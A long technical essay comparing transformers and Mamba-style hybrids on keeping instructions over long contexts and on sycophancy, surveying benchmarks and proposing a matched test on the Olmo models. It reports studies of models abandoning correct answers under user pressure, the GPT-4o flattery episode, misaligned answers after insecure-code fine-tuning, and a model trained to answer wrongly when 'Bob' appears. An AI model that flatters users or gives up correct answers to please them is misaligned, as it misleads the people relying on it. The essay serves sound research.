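In softmax attention, a rule loses influence when other tokens take up the attention weight. If the rule's key matches a query well enough to get 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the rule gets half of the total weight in a context with 1,000 ordinary tokens, but only 1.6 percent (1,000/61,000) in a context with 60,000. The rule is still in the cache, so a query that matches it better can restore its influence. For the rule to get half the weight among 60,000 tokens, its dot product with the query has to exceed the others by 11.0, compared with 6.9 among 1,000.

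Transformers can stop following an instruction after much less text than this. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots with different instructions talk to each other. They found significant drift from the original instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and attributed it partly to declining attention to the instructions. The models included LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, which are now old.

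In a fixed-state model with a constant forget gate α, a fraction αⁿ of the rule's strength remains after n tokens. After 4,096 tokens, 1.7 percent remains if α is 0.999, and 66 percent if α is 0.9999. Once a rule has faded below the noise from other entries, a better query cannot recover it.

A learned gate can protect the rule by varying from token to token. Mamba-2 computes its gate as

αₜ = exp(−aΔₜ)

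Here a is a positive number fixed after training, and Δₜ is a positive number the layer computes from the current token. Δₜ also sets how strongly the layer writes that token into its state. For a token that isn't worth storing, the layer can make Δₜ almost zero, which leaves the old content nearly intact and adds almost nothing.

After many tokens, the rule's remaining strength is exp(−aΣΔₜ). Suppose a is 1 and 60,000 tokens come after the rule. If Δₜ is 0.01 for 50 important tokens and 0.000001 for the rest, the sum is 0.56, and the rule keeps 57 percent of its strength.

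This protection is limited because one gate multiplies the whole state in each Mamba-2 head, so the head can't erase an old error log without also erasing the rule stored beside it. Some other designs, such as the form of linear attention called Lightning Attention (*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, 2026), give each head a fixed decay rate. A head with slow decay keeps the rule, but also keeps everything else for just as long.

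### Mamba-2 forgets too little

*Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that Mamba-2 forgets too slowly, whereas the decay calculation suggests that fixed-state models will forget their instructions too soon. In one layer of a pretrained model, three of the first eight heads kept more than 99.7 percent of the first token's strength after 8,000 tokens, the length of the training texts. At the same rate, about 98 percent would remain after 60,000 tokens.

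The passkey task tests recall by having a model find a five-digit number in a long stretch of filler text. All but the smallest Mamba-2 model were nearly perfect up to 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000 tokens their accuracy was poor or zero, even when the number appeared near the end. Interference from the earlier text still in the state is a more likely cause than decay, which can't explain why a model loses something it has just read.

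Making the models forget more reduced the damage without retraining. One method multiplied every gate by 0.9999 and wrote new tokens to the state a quarter less strongly. The multiplier alone leaves 44 percent of an entry's strength after 8,192 tokens and 4 percent after 32,000. A second method subtracted the contribution of older tokens, leaving only a recent window in the state. Both methods lowered the loss at long distances, but the first made predictions worse in short contexts. Neither would help a model keep a rule from the start of its context, because both work by removing old text.

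Ordinary training can make the problem worse. When Chen and colleagues trained a Mamba-2 model on texts of 512 tokens, its recall within that length improved as training went on, but its recall from longer contexts declined. Training calculates the loss only within the training length, where the model gains little by forgetting. A forecaster comparing this run's checkpoints by pretraining loss would therefore have expected long-context recall to improve when it was getting worse.

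Training on longer texts solved the problem. The researchers counted a model as having learned to forget if its loss on million-token texts never exceeded twice its highest loss within the training length. The training length needed grew linearly with the size of the state, by about 5,200 tokens for each additional million numbers. For a state of 10 million numbers, the fitted line gives about 47,000 tokens. After further training on long texts, a model with 370 million weights found the passkey almost perfectly in texts of 256,000 tokens, which was better than transformers of similar size.

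That result is encouraging for short rules at the start of a long context, but the passkey test uses repetitive filler that puts little new information into the state. The web pages and error logs an agent reads would fill the state much faster.

Training context length may also explain part of the drop in Falcon Mamba's RULER score, which Merrill and colleagues report as 68.2 at 4,000 tokens and zero at 64,000. Chen and colleagues note that developers trained most leading recurrent models of that period on contexts of less than 10,000 tokens, so 64,000 tokens was probably far longer than anything Falcon Mamba saw in training, which was not true of the two Olmo models. Training context length is less likely to explain the gap at 4,000 tokens, where Falcon Mamba was already almost 28 points behind Olmo 3, though the two models also had different training data.

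Plotting loss by token position reveals this kind of failure only if the plot extends well beyond the training length, where Mamba-2's loss rises sharply.

### Rules that stay fixed and rules that change

An agent may have to follow a rule that never changes, or one that is later revised. For instance, a user might ban all emails and later allow them to one client. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a benchmark with abstract versions of both situations. Its easiest tasks set variables to values that never change. In the next level, later statements can replace a value, and the model has to report the latest one. In two harder levels, a new value depends on an old one, through adding to a variable or swapping two variables.

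The researchers first trained 275-million-parameter models directly on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, then tested them on up to 64,000. Pure Gated DeltaNet models were perfect on both permanent and replaceable values at every length, and hybrids were nearly perfect. Transformers learned these tasks at the training lengths but did not generalize as far. Those with rotary position encoding stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length, while those without any position encoding began to fail as soon as sequences got longer than those in training.

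Language models with ordinary pretraining did not match these results. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid handled permanent values well but reached only about 90 percent on replaceable values, and lost accuracy as the sequences grew. At 275 million parameters, the architectures differed more. A pretrained transformer fell to chance on permanent values beyond 8,000 tokens, the maximum sequence length in its main pretraining, while a pure Gated DeltaNet model and a hybrid trained on the same data still did well.

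This is the closest to a controlled test of holding a fixed rule, and recurrent layers did better on it. But the small transformer had no position encoding, and omitting it had hurt transformers in the direct-training experiment. The researchers also did not match the models by loss. The results depend heavily on wording, too. Small models were nearly perfect on permanent values when the text resembled a RULER task and near chance when it described the same values as spreadsheet cells. The published comparison uses each model's best score over six such formats, so it may overstate how reliably the models would keep a rule in practice.

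Even the best models seem more likely to fail on rules that change than on rules that stay fixed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6 did well with permanent and replaceable values, but failed on the two harder levels once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. *LEAPS* (2026), which tested thirty models on contexts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, likewise found that even frontier models had much more trouble tracking a changing state than recalling facts.

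A wrong or missing answer doesn't always mean the model lost the information. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) ran StateBench tasks with a limit of 16,384 output tokens and recorded how often models reached it. It concludes that Opus's result on one of the harder levels at 32,000 tokens is not evidence that the model lost track of the state.

The same work tested keeping the changing values outside the language model. A small trained component picked out each update from the text, and a separate register stored the current values. With Olmo Hybrid, this gave the exact final state on 576 of 576 items written as code and 575 of 576 written as spreadsheets, both formats the component had been trained on. A similar component for a small Qwen model got no final states right on a format it had not been trained on, so this remedy depends on the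 component recognizing an instruction however the user phrases it.

### Obeying against habit

*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi et al., 2024) provides evidence on how models follow instructions when memory hardly matters. One of its tests, MemoTrap, asks a model to finish a well-known proverb with an unusual ending. The prompt is short enough for any model to retain, but the task is difficult because pretraining has made the usual ending very probable.

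The table compares transformers with fixed-state or hybrid models. The transformer's score comes first in each pair, and a higher score means the model followed the instruction more often.

| Models | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B and FalconMamba 7B | 38.9 and 58.8 | 60.8 and 56.2 |
| Gemma 2B and RecurrentGemma 2B | 47.7 and 54.7 | 58.9 and 51.3 |
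| Mixtral and Jamba | 36.1 and 69.3 | 42.3 and 74.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B and Mamba 2.8B | 51.0 and 47.3 | – |
| Pythia 2.8B and Mamba 1.4B | 51.0 and 47.5 | – |

In the first three pairs, the base model with recurrent layers followed the instruction more often. Huang and colleagues suggest that such models rely less on memorized text and more on the context. They point out that FalconMamba scored only 0.7 percent on a test of uncommon facts, compared with 17.5 percent for Falcon. But in their results FalconMamba scored higher on a test of general trivia, 64.1 to 58.7, so it had not simply memorized less. The training data and losses were not matched in these pairs, and either could explain the gap.

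Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same data, and Pythia, the transformer, did better at all five sizes that the two families roughly share. The last row shows the pair from the discussion of copying, whose losses are almost equal. Pythia's lead there of about 3 points is too small to mean much with one training run per model, but it casts doubt on whether recurrence itself produces the large advantages in the first three rows.

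Within each family, lower loss predicts worse instruction-following on this test. Pythia's score falls from 72.4 for the smallest model tested to 42.4 for the largest, and Mamba's falls from 71.6 to 47.3. The paper's text describes an improvement with size, but its results table shows this decline. Larger models have lower loss partly because they are better at predicting familiar phrases, which makes the usual ending of a phrase harder to override.

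Instruction tuning reversed the ranking within the Falcon and Gemma pairs. It raised Falcon's score by 22 points and slightly lowered FalconMamba's. The tuned Jamba is a later release, so its row doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

Huang and colleagues then tried to control for the differences between models. They took Llama-3-8B and either replaced some of its attention layers with Mamba layers or reset the same share of attention layers to random weights. They trained the new or reset layers on the same text and then gave all the models the same instruction tuning. Each score below is the mean of the model's MemoTrap and IFEval scores.

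| Changed layers | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% reset attention | 14.3 | 21.1 |
| 25% Mamba | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| 50% reset attention | 13.1 | 19.6 |
| 50% Mamba | 20.2 | 20.5 |

Before tuning, the models with Mamba layers led by 6 to 7 points, but afterward neither design had a consistent advantage. The base models' behavior therefore poorly predicted which design would follow instructions better after tuning. The paper gives no losses for these models, so the initial lead may only mean that the Mamba layers had recovered more of the original model's ability.

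### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

Developers have faced the same difficulty when choosing an architecture for products. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, built MiniMax-Text-01 as a hybrid of softmax attention and Lightning Attention. For its next series, M2, it returned to softmax attention over the whole context in every layer. The company's head of pretraining explained the change in October 2025.

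Sun reports in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, including one for long contexts. At a larger scale, it had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information. The team created a proxy metric for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. Sun did not know whether the metric would still track real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other hidden weaknesses.

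MiniMax also tried hybrids in which some layers attend only to a recent window of text. These hybrids have no fixed state, but their windowed layers still cannot read a rule outside the window. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives results for one such hybrid and a full-attention model of the same scale. The last three rows show results after supervised fine-tuning.

| Test | Full attention | Windowed hybrid |
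|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| RULER, finding common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, finding common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| IFBench (following checkable instructions) | 23.1 | 27.2 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 32.5 | 21.0 |

τ²-bench comes closest to testing instruction retention in use, because a customer-service agent has to follow a written policy while it deals with a simulated customer. The hybrid did better in retail and much worse in telecom, so the benchmark gives no clear verdict. IFBench, which checks only the next answer, would have favored the hybrid, yet MiniMax found that windowed hybrids performed significantly worse on agent tasks and other tests with more than 32,000 tokens of context.

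The deficits may arise because MiniMax made these hybrids by converting models already trained with full attention. Sun explains that the attention patterns used for retrieval form early and hardly change afterward. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, reports that windowed hybrids matched or beat full attention once each head could give little or no weight to any token. Sun had ruled out this mechanism as the explanation for MiniMax's results. MiniMax has since changed its approach again, and VentureBeat reports that its M3 model uses a new form of sparse attention, in which each token attends to only part of the context.

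## Sycophancy and other traits shaped by post-training

No published study seems to compare how often models of different architectures give in to mistaken users at equal pretraining loss. The closest is *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), which fine-tuned a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size, on the same chat data. Both models had been pretrained on the same text.

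The team then tried to change seven behaviors, including sycophancy, by adding a steering vector to each model's internal activity. The vector is the average difference in activity between answers that show a behavior and answers that don't. Steering changed the probability of some behaviors by up to 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer, but it had very little effect on sycophancy in either. The experiment measured how easily steering could change sycophancy, but not how sycophantic the models were to begin with. The team also did not match the models by loss.

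### Opinions, pushback and flattery

Sycophancy covers several behaviors, and a model can rank differently on each. Of the 70 papers reviewed in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim et al., 2026), 44 studied models that side with a user's error over a correct answer, and only 12 studied open flattery. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark that challenges a model's factual answers, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of personal advice.

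In the simplest test of sycophancy, the user suggests a wrong answer along with the question. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before MMLU questions. Seven models agreed with the wrong suggestion 63.7 percent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent. They agreed about as often whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert, but less often when the prompt attributed the opinion to other people.

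An agreement rate like this mixes deference with ignorance. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and never abandons them, but repeats the user's letter on 50 of the 60 it doesn't know. Its agreement rate is 50 percent, although it never gave up a correct answer. A stricter measure counts only the questions that the model answers correctly without the cue:

flip rate = (correct without the cue, user's wrong answer with it) / (correct without the cue)

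For the model in this example, the flip rate is zero.

Pushback tests challenge a model's answer with an expression of doubt, such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the challenge. The rate was 41 percent for Gemma-3-4B and 52 percent for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Gemma also corrected about a quarter of its wrong answers after the same challenge, so some of its changes may reflect a general readiness to revise. A useful control would ask for a second answer without expressing doubt.

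Social sycophancy is harder to score because there is often no correct answer. ELEPHANT compares a model's advice with people's responses to check whether the model more readily validates the user, accepts the user's framing of a conflict, or endorses questionable conduct. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, 94 percent of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about whether softened feedback and a deferential tone count as sycophancy.

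These differences matter when comparing architectures because a fixed-state model could do well on one test and badly on the other. With an opinion cue, the model only has to read a short sentence near the question, but with pushback it also has to use its earlier answer, which may be far back in a long conversation.

### An early dispute over base models

If base models grew more sycophantic as their loss fell, a forecaster could predict sycophancy from loss. Early evidence suggested that they did. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic asked models for their views after a user introduced themselves and stated an opinion. Larger models agreed with the user much more often. The amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, made little difference, and the pattern appeared even in models trained without it.

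The blogger nostalgebraist found this surprising, because a base model has little reason to predict confidently that the assistant in a conversation will share the user's opinion. In *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, nostalgebraist ran one of Anthropic's tests on OpenAI models. On average, the base model davinci gave the user's view a probability of 53.7 percent and the newer base model davinci-002 gave it 53.5 percent, where 50 percent would mean no preference. Sycophancy did not increase with size among the base models. An OpenAI employee commented on the post that the base version of GPT-4 scored 56.7 percent. But text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which had further training, were sycophantic.

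The discussion never settled why the two results differed. Perez suggested that the difference might come from measuring average probability instead of how often the user's answer was the more likely one, but nostalgebraist tried both measures and got similar results. Using Anthropic's prompt ending also made little difference. Another commenter suspected that Anthropic's models without reinforcement learning had already been given some training to act as assistants, though Perez's reply seems to rule this out. Different pretraining data could also explain the results, since a model trained on many agreeable conversations may predict agreement.

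### From base model to assistant

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with the assistants made from them, across five families of transformers with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It tests seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's wrong suggestion, an irrelevant argument, wrongly labeled examples and a false record of the model's own earlier answer. The table shows how many of each model's correct answers changed to the wrong answer that the cue favored.

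| Family | Base model | Assistant | Base as share of assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | about 5,950 | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | about 5,220 | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | about 5,630 | 1.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 | about 7,150 | 3.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 | 152% |

The counts exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because a base model that knows fewer answers has fewer to abandon. Gupta and colleagues also report the flip rate for OLMo-2, which was 5.3 percent for the base model and 57.7 percent after supervised fine-tuning. That difference is still very large, and both checkpoints come from the same pretraining run. Pretraining loss therefore can't determine how sycophantic an assistant will be, even within one architecture.

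The OLMo-2 rates cover all the cues, most of which are unrelated to a user's opinion. The OLMo-2 assistant followed a false record of its own earlier answer about 99 percent of the time, which probably raised its overall rate. The base models received the same prompts as the assistants, including a conversational format that they may not have handled correctly. The researchers read each answer as a single letter, with no reasoning beforehand, so the results may not apply to models that generate reasoning before answering.

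Gupta and colleagues also looked for traces of the cues inside the base models. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to separate questions on which the assistant had flipped from those on which it had resisted. The flipped questions might merely have been harder, so they repeated the test without the cue as a control. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random flipped case above a random resisted one (0.5 is chance). With the user's suggestion in the prompt, AUROC for the base models was 0.17 higher than in the control. For five other cues, the gain averaged only 0.03. Pretraining may therefore teach a model to register a user's suggestion, and post-training may then increase the suggestion's effect on the model's answers.

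Wang and colleagues seem to contradict this. Their seven models included the base models Pythia and OPT, and all seven agreed with the user at least 46.6 percent of the time. But they also counted questions the models couldn't answer. Pythia and OPT probably knew few of the answers, and repeating a letter from the prompt is a natural guess for a model trained only to continue text. That would be a form of copying, and architectures differ in how well they copy, so an opinion test on base models could show a gap between architectures that is unrelated to deference.

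The Qwen base model is an exception, since it flipped more often than the assistant trained from it. Qwen's developers used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it, which may have taught the base model to behave like an assistant. Gupta and colleagues couldn't test this explanation. If it is right, other developers who pretrain on text written by assistants may also get sycophantic base models, and an average loss on web text wouldn't reveal the sycophancy.

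A well-known case of sycophancy caused by post-training occurred in April 2025, when users complained that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had made the model excessively flattering. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI attributed the problem to overtraining the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which had weakened other reward signals that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem, and the company restored an earlier version within days.

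Loss could still help predict sycophancy among models with the same post-training, since stronger base models may respond differently to that training. Architecture could also help. The same preference training changed Olmo 3's and Olmo Hybrid's scores on several benchmarks by very different amounts, so it may have changed their sycophancy by different amounts too.

### Does a hybrid keep sycophancy in its state?

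*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026) suggests that architecture affects where a model represents sycophancy. The study examined four models that reason step by step before answering. Three were transformers trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The fourth, Falcon-H1R-7B, is a hybrid that combines attention with Mamba-2 and learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

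In each test conversation, the user described a personal worry and then suggested a wrong answer to a science question. In one, a user said a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggested that tidal waves were among the most common events at the edges of tectonic plates. The researchers kept only questions that the model usually answered correctly without this pressure.

The researchers looked for where a model committed to the wrong answer by generating 20 continuations from just before each sentence of its reasoning and 20 from just after. For example, if 16 of the first set and 5 of the second reached the correct answer, the sentence had lowered accuracy by 55 percentage points. They called a sentence a sycophantic anchor if it lowered accuracy by at least 50 points, and used lower thresholds in some tests.

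They then trained probes to recognize these anchors from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. As a baseline, they trained a classifier on only the words in each sentence. Duszenko (2026) gives the following accuracies in an earlier version of the paper, for a threshold of 20 points. The scores weight both classes equally, so guessing gives 50 percent.

| Model | Probe | Words only | Difference |
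|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% | +15.2 |
| Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% | −0.4 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | +2.9 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B (hybrid) | 67.2% | 75.9% | −8.7 |

The probe worked on the hybrid, but predicting from the words alone worked better. In another test, which measured how well probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from sentences that committed the model to the correct answer, the hybrid's probe scored 79.3 percent, higher than either Qwen model's.

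Duszenko and colleagues suggest that Falcon-H1R moves information about sycophancy into its Mamba state, where their probes couldn't read it. In an earlier version of their paper, they also said the model's sycophancy might show mainly in its word choice. No one has yet trained a probe on the Mamba state, and the existing evidence favors simpler explanations.

The Qwen models have no recurrent state, yet their probes also had almost no advantage over the words alone. Llama differs more from the two Qwen models than Falcon-H1R does, so the recurrent state isn't needed to explain most of the variation. Falcon-H1R was also trained differently from the other three models and is the only hybrid in the study, so the effects of training and architecture can't be separated.

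The paper's evidence from individual layers is inconsistent. The text reports probe accuracy of exactly 50 percent in layers 21, 27 and 34 of Falcon-H1R, but the results table gives 79.3 percent for layer 34. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50 percent on this measure, so some of the probes may have failed to train.

Duszenko and colleagues also describe a handoff from early transformer layers to later Mamba layers in Falcon-H1R, which doesn't fit the model's design. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that each block of a smaller Falcon-H1 model runs attention and Mamba-2 in parallel on the same input. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that each layer of the 7-billion-parameter version has about one attention head for every two state-space heads. Falcon-H1R is built on this family,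 so it has no separate Mamba layers.

A probe on a transformer's residual stream can miss information the model has stored, because the probe reads only one position, while the keys and values of all earlier tokens are in the cache. A transformer could keep the user's opinion in the cache and use it only at a later token, just as a hybrid could keep it in its recurrent state.

Probes have also worked well on a pure Mamba model. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and the transformer BTLM-3B to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tried to read the correct answer from the residual stream. A standard probe had an AUROC of 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM-3B. This suggests that a probe can recover the correct answer from a state-space model's residual stream even when the model answers wrongly.

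A direct test would train one probe on Falcon-H1R's Mamba state and another on its residual stream, using the same sentences, then do the same with a transformer's cache for comparison. Even a clear result would only show where each model stores the information. The published work doesn't compare how often the four models gave in.

### Refusal and insecure code

Refusal of harmful requests also depends heavily on post-training. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied transformers, state-space models, the recurrent model RWKV-6 and a hybrid, and found similar internal representations of refusal in all four architectures. The evidence was strongest for the transformers and state-space models, and weaker for RWKV-6 and the hybrid's attention layers. The best place to read the representation also varied by architecture, which is another reason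 to interpret a probe's failure on an unfamiliar design cautiously.

The finding makes it more plausible that models with different architectures learn much the same thing from post-training. But two models can represent refusal the same way and still refuse different numbers of requests. The models also came from several developers and were not matched by loss, so the study can't show how much the same post-training would change each one.

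Earlier research found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of unrelated questions. In a small hackathon experiment in January 2026, two researchers fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Nano, a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. No more than 0.6 percent of its answers were misaligned at any checkpoint.

The Mamba layers may not be the cause. Nemotron 3 Nano is also a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a transformer with a similar mixture of experts, stayed below 1 percent in another group's test. The hackathon team ran each condition only once and graded most checkpoints by keyword search and manual inspection, so its results are weak evidence about architecture.

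### Two opposite predictions

There are plausible reasons to expect fixed-state models to be either less or more sycophantic than transformers, but no one has tested either prediction at equal loss.

Fixed-state models may be less sycophantic if giving in to the user depends on looking up the user's exact words. Genadi and colleagues found that a few attention heads in the middle layers most influenced whether a model abandoned a correct answer. These heads attended unusually strongly to the user's expression of doubt. When they steered these heads away from sycophancy, the share of correct answers abandoned fell from 52 to 25 percent for Llama, but only from 41 to 34 percent for Gemma. A model that retrieves earlier text less precisely may have a weaker version of this mechanism, especially when the user gave the opinion thousands of tokens earlier.

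Fixed-state models may be more sycophantic because some of them favor recent text, and users often state an opinion or objection just before the model answers. In the experiments on repeated patterns, Mamba-2 usually followed the most recent example. Several base models with recurrent layers were also more willing than transformers to override a memorized proverb, but this difference did not appear in the pair trained on the same data. Poor recall could also make a model more likely to give in to pushback, if it loses track of the reasons for its first answer.

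Both could be right, depending on how far back the opinion appears. A fixed-state model might agree more often than a transformer when the opinion is in the last sentence and less often when it is 16,000 tokens back. An evaluator who tested only one distance could get either result.

### A test on the Olmo models

Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are the most practical pair for the missing test. Their losses are close, though not equal, and Ai2 gave them nearly the same post-training. An evaluator could test both models after pretraining, mid-training, instruction training and preference training. If the two base models rarely give in but the assistants differ, the difference arose during post-training. If the base models already differ, the evaluator should compare how much each model changes at every later stage.

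The main test would use multiple-choice questions that both models answer correctly in several neutral attempts. The evaluator would then ask each question in several ways:

- with a wrong answer that the user claims to believe
- with the same letter mentioned in a sentence that expresses no opinion, to measure simple copying
- with the user's opinion followed by 4,000 or 16,000 tokens of unrelated text before the question
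- with polite doubt after the model has given its correct answer
- with a neutral request to answer again, as a control for the doubt

At 16,000 tokens, the windowed layers in Olmo 3 can't attend directly to the opinion either, so this condition would compare two kinds of limited memory. A quarter of the layers in each model could still attend to it directly. The evaluator should store the hybrid's state in 32-bit numbers so that rounding errors don't affect the result. A separate set of personal-advice prompts could measure social sycophancy.

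The number of questions depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose one model gives in 30 percent of the time and the other 35 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

questions per model, in each condition. The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. If both models know the answers to 55 percent of the questions in the original pool, the pool must contain about 2,500.

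This formula treats the two models' answers as independent. Because both models get the same questions, the evaluator can instead compare their answers question by question, which usually requires fewer questions. For example, if one model gives in and the other doesn't on 25 percent of the questions, about 780 questions would be enough.

However many questions it uses, the test also needs a baseline for how much results vary between runs of the same architecture. The evaluator could repeat the post-training five times on each base model, using the same data but new random seeds. Suppose the share of answers a model abandons varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With one run per architecture, the standard error of the difference is 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, so a 5-point gap could easily be chance. With five runs each, the standard error falls to 1.9 points, and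 a 5-point gap is 2.6 times the standard error.

Repeating only the post-training would still not measure chance differences from pretraining, which Ai2 ran once for each model. The two models also had different pretraining data, which the Qwen result suggests can affect sycophancy. Training smaller models from several seeds on identical data could address both problems, provided the models answer enough questions correctly to test whether they abandon correct answers.

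Olmo Hybrid still has some full-attention layers, so finding no difference between the Olmo models would not rule out an effect of architecture in pure fixed-state models. The 8-billion-parameter transformer and Mamba-2 models that Waleffe and colleagues trained on the same 3.5 trillion tokens would be a better test of that. An evaluator would first have to measure both models' losses on the same held-out text, then give them identical post-training.
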